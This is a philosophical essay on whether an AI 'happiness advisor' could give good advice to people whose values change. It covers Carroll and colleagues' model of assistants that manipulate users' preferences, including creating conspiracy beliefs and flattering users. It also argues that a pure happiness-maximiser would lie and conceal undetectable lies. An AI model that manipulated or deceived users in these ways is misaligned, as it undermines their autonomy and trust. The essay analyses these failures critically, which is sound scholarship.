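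A happiness advisor would remove much of this ignorance. If it told the traveller that her enjoyment would be 8 for the durian and 6 for the pineapple, she could order sensibly without knowing what durian tastes like. She might not be so easily persuaded if it told her that she would score 9 as a vampire. Eating durian would leave her the same person, but the vampire who scores 9 may care about hardly anything she cares about now. She couldn't learn from a better forecast how much that 9 should matter to her.

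### Two lives and three selves

Suppose a man is choosing between life in the city and in a monastery. Three versions of him rate both lives from 0 to 10: his present self, the self he would become in the city, and the monk he would become in the monastery.

| | City life | Monastery |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 7 | 3 |
| City self | 8 | 1 |
| Monk | 2 | 9 |

An advisor that follows his present self recommends the city, but one that follows his later self can't recommend anything until it knows which later self he will have. The city self prefers the city by 7 points and the monk prefers the monastery by 7, so he will approve of either recommendation after following it.

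The advisor could instead let each self rate only the life it leads. The city then gets 8 and the monastery 9, so the advisor recommends the monastery. Bykvist defends this kind of approach in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006). In his view, what matters is only how you feel about a life while you are leading it, so the advisor should ignore the monk's 2 for the city and the city self's 1 for the monastery.

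Bykvist gives the example of a woman who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and being married if she doesn't. An advisor that always followed her current preference would tell her to marry, then to divorce, then to marry again, and each change would cost her money. Like the uncle with his changing views on law school, it would fail the test of consistency over time. An advisor that compared how she would feel about each life while living it could consistently recommend one.

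But none of the six numbers in the table has to measure felt happiness. The monk may rate his life at 9 because he believes a hard life is a holy one, yet feel only 6 on an average day because of the cold and the early prayers. If the city self usually feels 7, an advisor that counts only felt happiness recommends the city, which matches the present self's preference only by coincidence. If the monastery were warmer and the monk felt 8, the advisor would recommend the monastery, however much the present self disliked the idea.

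A hedonist can claim this as an advantage. Tastes vary from self to self, but an hour of contentment is equally good whichever tastes produced it, so the advisor can compare the selves by how happy each would be, without deciding which has the best standards.

### Whether the selves share a scale

In *What Will Be Best for Me?*, Baumann (2018) argues that neither happiness nor preference satisfaction provides such a currency for many of the most important decisions. His example is Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child. Whether or not she has one, she will be happy and strongly prefer the life she has. He calls such decisions self-confirming. Baumann stipulates that Simone knows all this, so her difficulty isn't the one Paul describes. He thinks there might be no fact about which life would be better for her, even if she knew everything there is to know.

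Baumann starts with preferences. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, had noted that a person's ideas of the good at different times may conflict radically. Baumann attributes to him the proposal that Simone should choose the life in which her preferences are better satisfied overall. To measure this, an advisor might assign 0 to the worst option a person has in mind and 1 to the best. Suppose Simone's life scores 0.78. She then learns of something she would like more than any option she had in mind, and the score falls to 0.58, though nothing in her life has become worse. The score only measures her life against the options she considers, and a mother and a childless woman will consider different ones. Comparing their scores, Baumann says, is like deciding that Jill is a better athlete than Jo because Jill came second in a high-jump competition and Jo came third in a marathon.

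He then makes three similar points about happiness. Two possible Simones may have different limits, so an event that takes one close to the top of her range may leave the other no less happy but well below the top of hers. They may also differ in sophistication, with one able to feel only five grades of happiness, from very bad to super, and the other fifteen. And they may judge happiness by different standards of a good life. Many people would say that Wittgenstein was unhappy for much of his life, but he reportedly called it wonderful at the end.

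The points about limits and sophistication seem weaker to me than the argument about preferences. If a small cup is full and a large one is half full, there is still a fact about which holds more water, and a thermometer marked in tenths of a degree measures the same thing as one marked in whole degrees. Baumann dismisses as hopeless the idea that both Simones would have definite amounts of the same stuff, but anyone who adds up felt happiness over a life already assumes something like this when comparing a woman at twenty with the same woman at sixty. The Wittgenstein example is more of a problem for life satisfaction, since Wittgenstein's verdict on his life isn't a report of how his days felt.

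Baumann also accepts that people can make rough comparisons between possible selves. He says that joining the French Foreign Legion would make him miserable, while continuing his civilian life would be fine. It would be surprising if an awful future and a good one shared a scale but two good futures did not. More plausibly, the comparison becomes vaguer as the lives get closer in value. An advisor could then warn Simone against a terrible marriage but might have no basis for preferring life in a monastery at 9 to life in a city at 8.

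Such lives may not be exactly equal either. If they were, adding a hundred pounds to one of them should settle the choice, but hardly anyone would decide whether to have a child that way. The philosopher Ruth Chang says such options are "on a par", which she considers a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Baumann replies that knowing this wouldn't tell Simone what to do. Parity would also be a problem for the happiness advisor, whose formula gives each option a single number and so can't represent it. Baumann concludes that the usual theories face serious problems here, but doesn't claim to have proved that rational choice is impossible.

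### Giving every self a vote

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks no single self should settle the matter. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a post on a Cardiff University blog about his book, he treats a person as a collective of successive selves. The present self decides for the collective, but will soon pass that power to its successor. Because its decisions affect future selves, it is obliged to consider their values, though it may perhaps give its own slightly more weight. Pettigrew thinks past selves should have a say too.

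For the man choosing between the city and the monastery, let *w* be the weight of the values he has had up to now and 1 − *w* the weight of those he will have later. The city scores 7*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − *w*. The monastery scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 6*w*. The city scores higher when *w* is above 0.2.

Suppose he has had his present values for twelve years and expects to live forty more. If every year has equal weight, *w* is 12/52, or about 0.23, and he should choose the city. If past years count half as much, *w* is 6/46, or about 0.13, and he should enter the monastery. The method is useful for identifying exactly what the disagreement is about, but the result depends on weights that he can't get from forecasts of his happiness. It also assumes that he can compare the monk's 9 with the city self's 8, so Baumann's doubts apply here too. An advisor that gave weight to his present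 dislike of the monastery, even if he would be happier there, would no longer be a happiness advisor.

### Changing the wants instead of the circumstances

The monk's new values are a side effect of living in a monastery. But an advisor could also recommend changing someone's values directly, because the person would be happier with different ones.

Richard Arneson imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. He then considers a pill that would increase the total satisfaction of his desires over his lifetime by making him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. If the pill would also make him feel happier, a happiness advisor has to recommend it. An advisor that maximises desire satisfaction has to recommend it too, if it counts the desires the pill would create as well as those he has now.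 Counting only global desires, which are desires about his life as a whole, dealt with Parfit's addictive drug but doesn't help here, because Arneson's pill changes those desires too.

Nobody who took the pill would regret it. The lack of regret among the earring's wearers is therefore weaker evidence that they lived well than it seems, because advice that changed their wants to fit their lives would also leave them without regrets, however bad those lives were.

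*Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (Dorsey 2019) states the puzzle in general terms. If satisfying our preferences is good for us, and it is prudent to do what is good for us, then getting what we want and learning to want what we already have seem equally prudent. Most people find this hard to believe. The paper argues that this conclusion follows only on disputable accounts of what preference theories value and of what makes something a prudential reason, meaning a reason based on one's own good.

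Dorsey later developed his answer using a case that Heathwood (2024) examines at length in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change*. Faith is an air force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that would make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, even though he accepts that she would be equally well off either way. He argues that a fact can't count in favour of an action if it only counts once you have performed the action. Faith will prefer being a pilot only if she takes the pill, so that preference can't be a reason to take it.

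Under this principle, the monk's 9 can't be a reason for the man to enter the monastery, because that rating exists only if he enters. For the same reason, the city self's 8 can't be a reason to choose the city. That leaves his present ratings, which favour the city by 7 to 3. If he were like Simone, whom Baumann lets us imagine as too young to have a view about children, he would have no present ratings, and the principle would give him no basis for choosing.

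Heathwood replies with a more ordinary case, in which Faith needs no pill and would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about it a little longer, without learning anything new. The structure is the same, so Dorsey should say that thinking longer would be a mistake, and that seems wrong. Heathwood suspects that the original case misleads us because people dislike mind-altering pills, because Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for so long, and because astronauts seem to achieve more than pilots.

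To remove these influences, he describes Riesen, who has to paint his new house white or grey. Riesen prefers white now but would prefer grey if he thought about it longer, and he will be happy with whichever colour he picks. Heathwood says that surely prudence doesn't require Riesen to hurry and choose white before he changes his mind. Heathwood concludes that changing one's wants to fit the world is as prudent as changing the world to fit one's wants. He adds that anyone who disagrees about Faith could say that her good depends on what she would want now if she foresaw everything. On that view, which Henry Sidgwick described, becoming an astronaut would be better for her, and it would still be prudent for people to do what is best for them.

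Heathwood is convincing about house paint. But Riesen has preferred white for only a few minutes, and grey paint won't take away anything he loves, whereas Arneson would lose Sam. By removing long-held desires from the example, Heathwood may have removed what makes the pill objectionable. The Riesen case shows that there is no special reason to preserve a new and idle preference, but it doesn't show that the same is true of an attachment.

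Some philosophers would build this into the theory of what is good for a person. On one version, it is good for people to get what they already want or would have come to want anyway, but giving them a new want and satisfying it can't make up for the loss of an old one. On this version, Arneson should refuse the pill because nothing he now cares about supports taking it. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes could still take a pill to stop the craving, and someone whose wants are so hard to satisfy that he would gladly exchange them could take a pill to change them. John Rawls made a related complaint that theories treat us as "bare persons" if they would have us abandon any attachment for greater satisfaction.

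It is less clear what this view implies about parents who teach a child to love music. A defender could say that the child was already disposed to enjoy it, which isn't true of someone whose dispositions a pill has replaced. That works for music, but it will often be hard to tell whether someone has discovered a taste or acquired one. The view at least explains why we'd be sorry, for a friend's sake, if he swallowed Arneson's pill by accident. If lives with such different wants aren't comparable, as Baumann's argument suggests, we would have no reason to be sorry, and I find that difficult to accept.

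In *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good*, Shogenji (2025) tries to combine the two sides of this dispute. He outlines a theory that bases a person's wellbeing on attitudes such as desiring something, enjoying it or believing it to be good, but that can still provide objective guidance. An advisor using such a theory could perhaps tell a man that other values would serve him better than his own, without relying on a list of things that are good for everyone. Anyone who defends a theory of this kind must either accept Arneson's pill or find something wrong with values that would serve the man very well by their own standards.

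### An assistant that influences its own judge

Conversation can also change what people want. Suppose Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for fast food. Later, she asks it to ignore this and order her a burger. If its training rewards it for her later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well, in which case she ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied.

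This example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which presents a formal model of the problem. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is some evidence that the influence is real, since the friendlier chatbots left people keener on AI companionship.

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in steps. At each step *t*, the world is in a state *s*, the assistant takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state. A reward function R scores the step, and the assistant looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. They add a variable θ for everything about the person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, and the assistant's actions can change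 θ as well as *s*. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The choice between the city and the monastery is one example.

Another is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the assistant shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. If it stops, he returns to his natural state. He scores the first showing at −100, but scores each further one at +100. Suppose that the assistant maximises the sum of his evaluations at the time of each step:

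U = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

After three steps, showing Bob the theories has earned −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so an assistant that plans more than two steps ahead will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this way of scoring real-time reward and note its intuitive appeal as a way to maximise happiness as people experience it. The assistant is a happiness advisor if each score measures how Bob feels.

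They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average score after the change is higher than any policy could achieve without it, an assistant that plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change. A shorter planning horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others. For instance, clickbait pleases a user at first and only later makes him distrust the recommendations, so an assistant that looks one step ahead will keep choosing it.

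The obvious response is to maximise something else, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight alternatives. One of their test cases is Derek, whom they adapt from Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it and would hate it if he became one.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's own at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
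| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Ignores all earlier objections, so it rewards manipulation even more |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, applied to every step | Locks in early views, and keeps Derek in a life he hates |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the assistant | Can't aim at better views than those, and still makes Derek a poet |
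| Constrained real-time | As in real-time reward, but the assistant must not alter how the person's views develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Favours clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and satisfying it can still change the person's values |
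| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Derek's case shows why it isn't enough to follow a person's initial wishes. An assistant that follows them has no direct reason to change them, but it will urge Derek to become a poet, and this changes them anyway. He then scores every step at −10, while the assistant keeps encouraging him because the earlier Derek would have approved. Final reward has the opposite fault, since the assistant only needs to please the person as he is at the end. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers after reading them, and suggest that this may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

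ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised themselves, is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every self the person could become thinks it at least as good as the assistant doing nothing. It then rules out any policy if another allowed policy is better for one self and worse for none. If the man would choose the city without advice, an advisor using ParetoUD can't send him to the monastery, because his present self and his city self would both object. If he would enter the monastery without advice, it can't send him to the city, because the monk would object. In both cases it lets him do what he was going to do anyway. This protects him from manipulation, but having no advisor would protect him equally well.

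When the assistant offers Bob conspiracy theories, people often think his original self is obviously the right one to follow. If it offered him novels instead, and he hated reading at first but came to love it, many people would side with the later Bob, even though the numbers could be exactly the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure of a case may not be enough to identify the right objective. Somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate, and a forecast of happiness doesn't include that judgement.

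Their deliberately simple examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The model also assumes that the assistant knows every reward function, which makes its task easier than in practice. More important here, the model has no direct way to express a preference about how one's own preferences change, such as Arneson's wish not to lose his love for Sam because of a pill. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this in future work. They remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves.

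### Whether the wearer survives

The monk may disagree with the man who entered the monastery, but he remembers packing his bags, and nobody doubts that he is the one who is happy there. It is less clear that the earring's wearer is the one enjoying her successful life, because by the end the part of her brain that used to do her reasoning has wasted away. Readers argued in 2026 about whether she is still there to enjoy it. Scott Alexander's narrator says that the earring now lies buried "where it can do no further harm".

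The argument that the wearer survives starts from the fact that she still lives a coherent life. If her neocortex is no longer storing her memories and plans, something else must be, and the earring is the only candidate. Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character that links a person from one day to the next. If the earring maintains that chain, the wearer may have moved to new hardware instead of dying. In a similar case, from Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me", people carry a jewel in their heads that gradually learns to match the activity of their brains, until doctors discard the brain and the jewel takes over.

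Critics reply that Egan's jewel is supposed to do what the brain would have done, whereas the earring gives better advice than the wearer would have thought of. Its decisions may serve her goals, but they aren't the ones she would have made. One critic pointed out that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied the moves of the program Stockfish, he would win more games but do less of the playing himself. On this view, anything that makes better decisions than the wearer is a different decision-maker, whatever it is made of.

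The jewel and the earring do differ, but the difference proves less than the critics want. A man who takes medication for attention deficit disorder may also make better decisions than he would without it, and we don't say that someone else has replaced him. But the medication helps him think, while the earring eventually leaves its wearer nothing to think about. The earring's skill at predicting the wearer also doesn't show that she is inside it. A scientist could predict everything an ant will do without having the ant's mind inside her own. The earring might be running the wearer's mind, or it might only contain a very good model of what pleases her, and the story doesn't rule out either.

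An advisor needs to know whether the wearer survives the change, because it is supposed to maximise the happiness of the person it advises. If she no longer exists, the happiness of the later years belongs to somebody else or to nobody, and "better for you" is false however happy those years seem. Parfit held that psychological connections come in degrees, so she might also survive in part. A happy year late in the process might then count for less than a happy year before it began, and the advisor can't work out how much less just from knowing exactly how happy each year will be.

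## When giving the advice changes whether it is true

Even if an advisor knows exactly how happy someone will be, telling her may make the prediction false. For example, a friend who promises a party guest the best night of her life may spoil the night by promising it. A happiness advisor runs this risk more often than most advisors, because each piece of its advice also reminds the person that she is supposed to be enjoying herself. Long before psychologists tested the idea, philosophers suspected that people who keep this in mind end up less happy.

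### Aiming at happiness

In his *Autobiography* (1873), John Stuart Mill describes a breakdown at twenty, when he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once and realised that he wouldn't. He still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, but decided that people find it only by caring about something else, such as an art or other people's happiness. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), called it the fundamental paradox of hedonism that a desire for pleasure defeats itself when it becomes too dominant. He didn't think this caused much practical difficulty, because someone who understood the danger could take an interest in other things.

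Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein tried to produce the paradox in a laboratory in *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating* (2003). They played people Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, chosen because listeners may find it hard to say whether they are enjoying it. Some people just listened. Others tried to make themselves as happy as possible, moved a slider throughout to show how happy they felt, or did both. Using the slider lowered people's happiness, both on a numerical scale and when they adjusted a cartoon face between a frown and a smile. Trying to be happy mainly lowered their reported mood. Schooler and colleagues call these results preliminary and offer another explanation for the slider's effect. Perhaps the slider made people notice how little they were enjoying the music, rather than spoiling it, while people who didn't use it assumed that they must feel better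 after listening to music.

In the last week of 1999, the same researchers asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve, and later asked how the night had gone. Eighty-three percent enjoyed it less than they had expected. On a ten-point scale, enjoyment fell short of expectations by an average of 2.43 points among those who had planned a big party and 0.9 among those who hadn't planned to celebrate.

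This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who expect more have more room to be disappointed. Each extra point of expected enjoyment went with 0.82 points more disappointment, and so with about 0.18 points more actual enjoyment. Stronger evidence is that people who had planned to spend longer on preparations enjoyed the night less than others who expected the same amount of fun and planned to spend as much money. But we can't tell from a survey whether this was because they had tried too hard to be happy or because they had more cleaning up to do.

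Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, explain how the paradox might work. A student who cares a great deal about her marks can be disappointed with them and still do well. But if she cares a great deal about being happy, disappointment with how happy she is makes her less happy. This should happen mainly when things are going well, since at a funeral, for example, she would expect to feel low and so wouldn't be disappointed.

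The researchers first surveyed 59 women in Denver. Among those who had experienced little stress, the women who valued happiness more had less pleasant moods, lower life satisfaction and more symptoms of depression. The standardised coefficients were large (−0.75, −0.60 and 0.59). Among women who had experienced a lot of stress, all three coefficients were close to zero.

To test whether valuing happiness was the cause, Mauss and colleagues ran an experiment with 69 younger women. Some read a fake newspaper article claiming that happier people are more likely to be successful, healthy and popular. The others read the same article with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. Each woman then watched a two-minute film clip. When the clip showed a figure skater winning a gold medal, the women who had read about happiness felt less happy than the others and were more disappointed with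 their own reaction (3.06 against 1.71 on a scale from 1 to 9). When it showed a husband losing his wife, the two groups felt about the same. Women who had read about happiness tried harder to feel good whichever clip they watched, so the researchers attribute the lower happiness to disappointment rather than effort. However, only 35 women saw the skater, and the researchers measured disappointment at the same time as happiness, so it is unclear which caused the other.

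The questionnaire for the Denver survey also mixed different attitudes to happiness. Two of its seven statements were "Feeling happy is extremely important to me" and "If I don't feel happy, maybe there is something wrong with me". A third was "I would like to be happier than I generally am", which unhappy people are likely to agree with whatever they value. In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), Felicia Zerwas, Mauss and two other psychologists separated wanting to be happy from worrying about whether one is. Worrying was associated with lower wellbeing and with feeling bad about one's own feelings, but wanting to be happy was not. People can apparently have happiness as a goal without much harm if they don't keep judging how happy they are.

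Schooler and colleagues suggest three reasons why pursuing happiness might fail: people have wrong ideas about what will make them happy, they treat things such as a concert as a mere means to happiness, and they keep checking whether the pursuit is working. A reliable advisor would correct the wrong ideas. But it might encourage the other two problems, because someone who goes to a concert on its advice knows that she is there to be happy.

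### Leaving happiness to the advisor

In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), the philosopher Peter Railton argued that we can judge our actions by a standard without having to think about it while we act. One of his examples is a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. He would win more often if he thought less about winning and more about the game. Similarly, what Railton calls a sophisticated hedonist can love her friends for their own sake, as long as she would change her way of life if it turned out to be bad for her happiness.

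A woman who sings in a choir still has to check now and then whether it is making her happy. Schooler and colleagues compare this to a pilot who usually relies on the autopilot but sometimes takes the controls, and they admit that it is hard to know when to do so. An outside advisor could do the checking for her. If the choir stopped making her happy, the advisor would notice and tell her, and until then she could concentrate on singing.

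Whether the advice works depends on how the advisor phrases it. "Ring your sister, she's had bad news" makes the woman think about her sister, whereas "Better for you if you ring your sister" makes her think about herself. The earring phrases all its advice the second way until it switches to hisses and clicks. Leaving out "Better for you if you" wouldn't help much if she knew the advisor's rule, because she would still know why it told her to ring, and her sister might mind if she found out. The hisses and clicks avoid the problem, since an instruction to contract the biceps doesn't mention happiness, but by then the wearer has stopped thinking about what she is doing.

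Giving reasons may also reduce her enjoyment. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose an art poster to take home. Those who first analysed why they felt as they did about each poster were less satisfied with their choices two weeks later and less likely to have hung them up. They had to come up with their own reasons, so hearing an advisor's reasons might do less harm. Still, the advice that makes someone happiest may sometimes come without an explanation, and so could fail the test that requires a reason she can recognise.

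### When no recommendation is true

A recommendation can also spoil what it recommends. One of the first readers of Scott Alexander's story "The Whispering Earring" compared the earring to a video game walkthrough, which tells players what to do next when it would be more fun to figure that out themselves.

Suppose a man is deciding whether to spend Sunday fishing or at a museum. He dislikes being told what to do, so whichever outing the advisor recommends will bring him 2 points less happiness.

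| What the advisor says | Happiness if he goes fishing | Happiness if he goes to the museum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 4 |
| "Better for you if you go fishing" | 3 | 4 |
| "Better for you if you go to the museum" | 5 | 2 |

Suppose a man is choosing between fishing and a museum. If the advisor says nothing, he would be happier fishing. If it recommends fishing, he would be happier at the museum, so its advice is false. If it recommends the museum, he would be much happier fishing, so that advice is false too. The advisor can't truthfully recommend either outing, even though it knows everything about him.

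This only happens when two options are close. If the better option is worth *a*, the worse one *b*, and a recommendation costs *d*, then recommending the better one is true only if

a − d > b

The advisor can therefore recommend an option truthfully only if its lead, *a* − *b*, is greater than *d*. Here the lead is 1 and *d* is 2, so the advisor cannot truthfully recommend fishing. If the museum were worth only 1, the advisor could, because the person advised would still prefer fishing by 3 to 1. Advice about breakfast is not necessarily riskier than advice about marriage, even though less usually depends on breakfast, because people tend to resent advice about marriage more.

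Some people enjoy things more when an advisor they trust has recommended them. If someone's enjoyment without advice would be 5 for fishing and 4 for the museum, and a recommendation adds 2 points, then recommending fishing gives 7 for fishing and 4 for the museum, while recommending the museum gives 5 for fishing and 6 for the museum. Either recommendation would be true once the advisor made it, so an advisor that cared only about being right could choose either.

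Philosophers have studied a related problem in decisions people make for themselves. Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, discuss theories on which what you ought to do, given your beliefs, sometimes depends on what you believe you will do. A standard example, which *Tournament Decision Theory* explains in detail, is Death in Damascus. You can stay in Aleppo or go to Damascus, and Death, whose predictions are extremely reliable, will be waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. The closer you come to choosing one city, the more likely it is that Death is there, so the better the other looks. Whichever city you choose, your choice gives you evidence that the other would have been better.

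An advisor that will only make a true recommendation has similar trouble with the man's Sunday, because recommending either outing makes the other one better. But your choice of Damascus is only evidence that Death predicted it, whereas the advisor's recommendation causes the outing to be less enjoyable.

This difference matters when a coin can make the choice. In Arif Ahmed's version of the story, you can pay a small fee to let a coin decide, and Death can't predict how it will land. The fee is well worth paying because it gives you an even chance of escaping. A coin wouldn't help the advisor make a true recommendation. Even if the man didn't mind being told to toss one, he would average 4.5, which is less than the 5 he could still get by going fishing.

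An advisor that cares only about the man's happiness has an easier task than one that must make a true recommendation. *Tournament Decision Theory* points out that how much happiness an option would produce doesn't depend on whether anyone chooses it. The same is true of the advisor's possible remarks. How happy the man would be if it recommended fishing is a fact before it speaks, so it can compare its possible remarks just as it compares his possible outings.

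### Choosing words by their effect

Let *u* stand for something the advisor could say, including nothing at all. It can give each remark a value:

V(u) = Σ P(o | u) × H(o)

The advisor can calculate expected happiness as before, but for remarks instead of options. If it has a finite number of possible remarks, at least one has the highest expected happiness, so there is always a best thing to say, even when no recommendation would be true.

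That depends on how the man would respond. Suppose he would go to the museum if the advisor said nothing, because he usually goes on Sundays.

| What the advisor says | If he does as he is told | If he does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Museum, 4 | Museum, 4 |
| "Better for you if you go fishing" | Fishing, 3 | Museum, 4 |
| "Better for you if you go to the museum" | Museum, 2 | Fishing, 5 |

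If he does as he is told, the advisor should say nothing, and he loses only the extra point he would have had from fishing. If he does the opposite of what he is told, the advisor should tell him to go to the museum. He will then go fishing and have the best day available to him, so the advisor has to lie to him to maximise his happiness.

The advisor might avoid lying by giving a hint. If it truthfully mentions to him that the trout are biting, he may decide to go fishing and get the full 5 points. Unlike the lie, this also gives him a good reason to go. But if he realises the hint is a recommendation, he gets only 3 points from fishing. Silence can also give the advisor away, because he may wonder why an advisor that usually has an opinion has none about Sunday. The advisor could also say, "You would have enjoyed fishing more if I had kept quiet", which is true but doesn't help him.

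An honest advisor could rule out false remarks and choose the best of the rest. It would always have an option, because saying nothing is never false. If hints don't work on the contrary man, he loses one point because the advisor is honest. Most people would probably accept so small a loss to have an advisor they could believe. The happiness advisor can't accept even that loss for the sake of honesty itself, because its rule counts only the man's happiness.

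The advisor does have to consider what happens if he discovers the trick. He might stop trusting its advice about his health, and the trick would stop working because he would learn to hear "museum" as a recommendation to go fishing. These are good reasons for an ordinary advisor to be honest, since it can rarely be sure that a lie will stay hidden. They matter less to an advisor that can forecast perfectly, because it knows which lies he will never discover.

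### The earring's first advice

The earring first says "Better for you if you take me off", and then spends years advising people who keep it on. The later advice can be consistent with the first. A mountain guide may tell a party not to cross a glacier and then, if they cross anyway, tell them to keep left of the flags. Keeping left is the best option once they are on the glacier, though staying off it would have been better.

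Suppose a woman's remaining life is worth 70 if she takes the earring off at once, 60 if she keeps it on and follows its advice, and 40 if she keeps it on and ignores the advice. This single ranking makes "take me off" true, and it also makes the later advice true if that advice means "better for you, given that I'm staying on".

The later advice assumes that she will keep the earring on, even though she could remove it at any moment. Stephen White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, defends a similar way of thinking about one's own conduct. He argues that because people are imperfect and have to manage themselves, they should consider how they are likely to go wrong. He answers the objection that this evades responsibility, since someone who refuses to buy biscuits because he would eat the whole packet seems to treat his own greed as outside his control. That objection has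 less force against an advisor, which isn't responsible for the woman's choices in the same way. But the advisor can influence them, so it should be sure that she won't change her mind before it assumes she will keep the earring on.

This makes it puzzling that the earring never repeats its first suggestion. If taking the earring off would still make her happiest, then it isn't telling her what would make her happiest when it recommends bread for breakfast. Perhaps taking it off is no longer best because she is out of practice at deciding for herself, but that can hardly be true on the first morning unless the damage is very quick. Or perhaps the earring knows that she would ignore the suggestion again and that hearing it every day would only worry her. An advisor that chose its words by their effect would then drop the subject. But Alexander's description requires the earring to always tell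 her what would make her happiest, and it would no longer be doing that.

Whether the first advice is true also depends on what the listener would do next. The reader who planned to wear the earring only a day or two a week wondered whether it would still first tell him to take it off. If occasional use would make him happier than none, that advice would be false for him. In the story, the visiting sage confirms from the records and from every living wearer that the first suggestion was always the same. This implies that either nobody would have stuck to occasional use, or even occasional use would have done harm.

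Alexander stipulates that the earring is always right, so when it first tells people to take it off, it can't be using the museum trick, which requires a false recommendation. Without that stipulation, a suspicious reader might think the earring says this to contrary people because it wants them to keep it on, since everyone who does keep it on has ignored that first recommendation.

### Whether the wearers regretted it

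The chronicle's claim that nobody disobeyed the earring without regret is harder to explain. Taken literally, it implies that every wearer regretted keeping the earring on, although wearers usually ended up rich and much loved.

Regret doesn't rule out a happy life. A woman may always regret turning down a place at drama school and still be very happy with her family and work. Likewise, a wearer whose life is worth 60 but could have been worth 70 may have a good life and still regret something. But unlike the drama school decision, the decision to keep the earring on can be reversed in seconds. If the wearers regretted it, they presumably had some reason not to remove the earring. Perhaps they had become so dependent on it that removing it would have made things worse. Or perhaps the chronicle only covers disobedience after the first suggestion. That would be the simplest explanation, but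 then we could learn nothing from the chronicle about the decision to keep the earring on.

Many readers treat the earring's first advice, "better for you if you take me off", as a confession that it is harmful. If the earring is always right, this reading is hard to avoid, because the advice is true only if keeping the earring on is worse for the wearer. These readers then have to explain how such a successful life could be worse than an ordinary one. It might be successful without feeling happy. Or the wearer might not survive the wasting of her brain. Suppose that without the earring she would have forty years at a happiness of 6, a total of 240. With it, she has ten years at 8, a total of 80, and then thirty excellent years that belong to somebody else or to nobody. The earring would be right to tell her to take it off, even though her neighbours would see forty happy years.

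*Contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring* argues that the first advice is closer to informed consent. On this reading, the earring knows that many people would see what it does to the brain as a kind of death, while others would call it a transformation. So it warns each wearer before it begins, and serves her faithfully if she continues. The essay's best point is that an earring that can run someone's life perfectly could easily have lied to her. The essay concedes that the consent falls well short of modern medical standards, and that the earring may only be meeting a minimum obligation.

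A surgeon who told a patient only that she would be better off without an operation, and then operated because she stayed on the table, wouldn't have obtained informed consent, because the patient needs to know what the surgeon is going to remove. The warning about the earring likewise contains a verdict but no reason, so it fails the test of a recognisable reason even though it may be true.

The consent reading also changes what "better for you" means. If a woman would be happier wearing the earring, but it warns her because she would regard the change as death, then its advice follows her values rather than maximising her happiness. The essay's author, who doesn't regard such a change as death, suspects he might not receive the warning. Nothing in the story supports his suspicion, since every wearer received the warning, though perhaps none of them shared his view. The confession reading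 fits better because it leaves both the earring's rule and its accuracy as Alexander describes them.

Neither reading explains why no wearer ever regretted following the advice. *Contra the usual interpretation* allows that something may have prevented wearers from expressing regret. They may also have become unable to feel it, because regret requires comparing what happened with what might have happened, and this probably needs the part of the brain that wastes away.

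A wearer who can no longer think for herself couldn't regret disobeying the earring, so the regrets in the chronicle must come from the early days, when wearers still could and sometimes ignored advice. Their satisfaction with the early advice also counts as evidence, because a woman whose brain is intact can judge whether she enjoyed her breakfast. The lack of regret in later decades is much weaker evidence, since by then there may have been nobody left who could regret anything.

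## Wireheading: what the advisor recommends when every means is open

The advisor has so far recommended things like walks, jobs and museums, which make people happy through what happens to them. Wireheading produces pleasure or reward directly, for instance by stimulating the brain, without the events that normally cause it. A happiness advisor has no rule against this, because it judges options only by how happy they will make someone. Whether it would ever recommend wireheading depends partly on what brain stimulation does, and the best-known experiments are easy to misread.

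### Rats at the pedal

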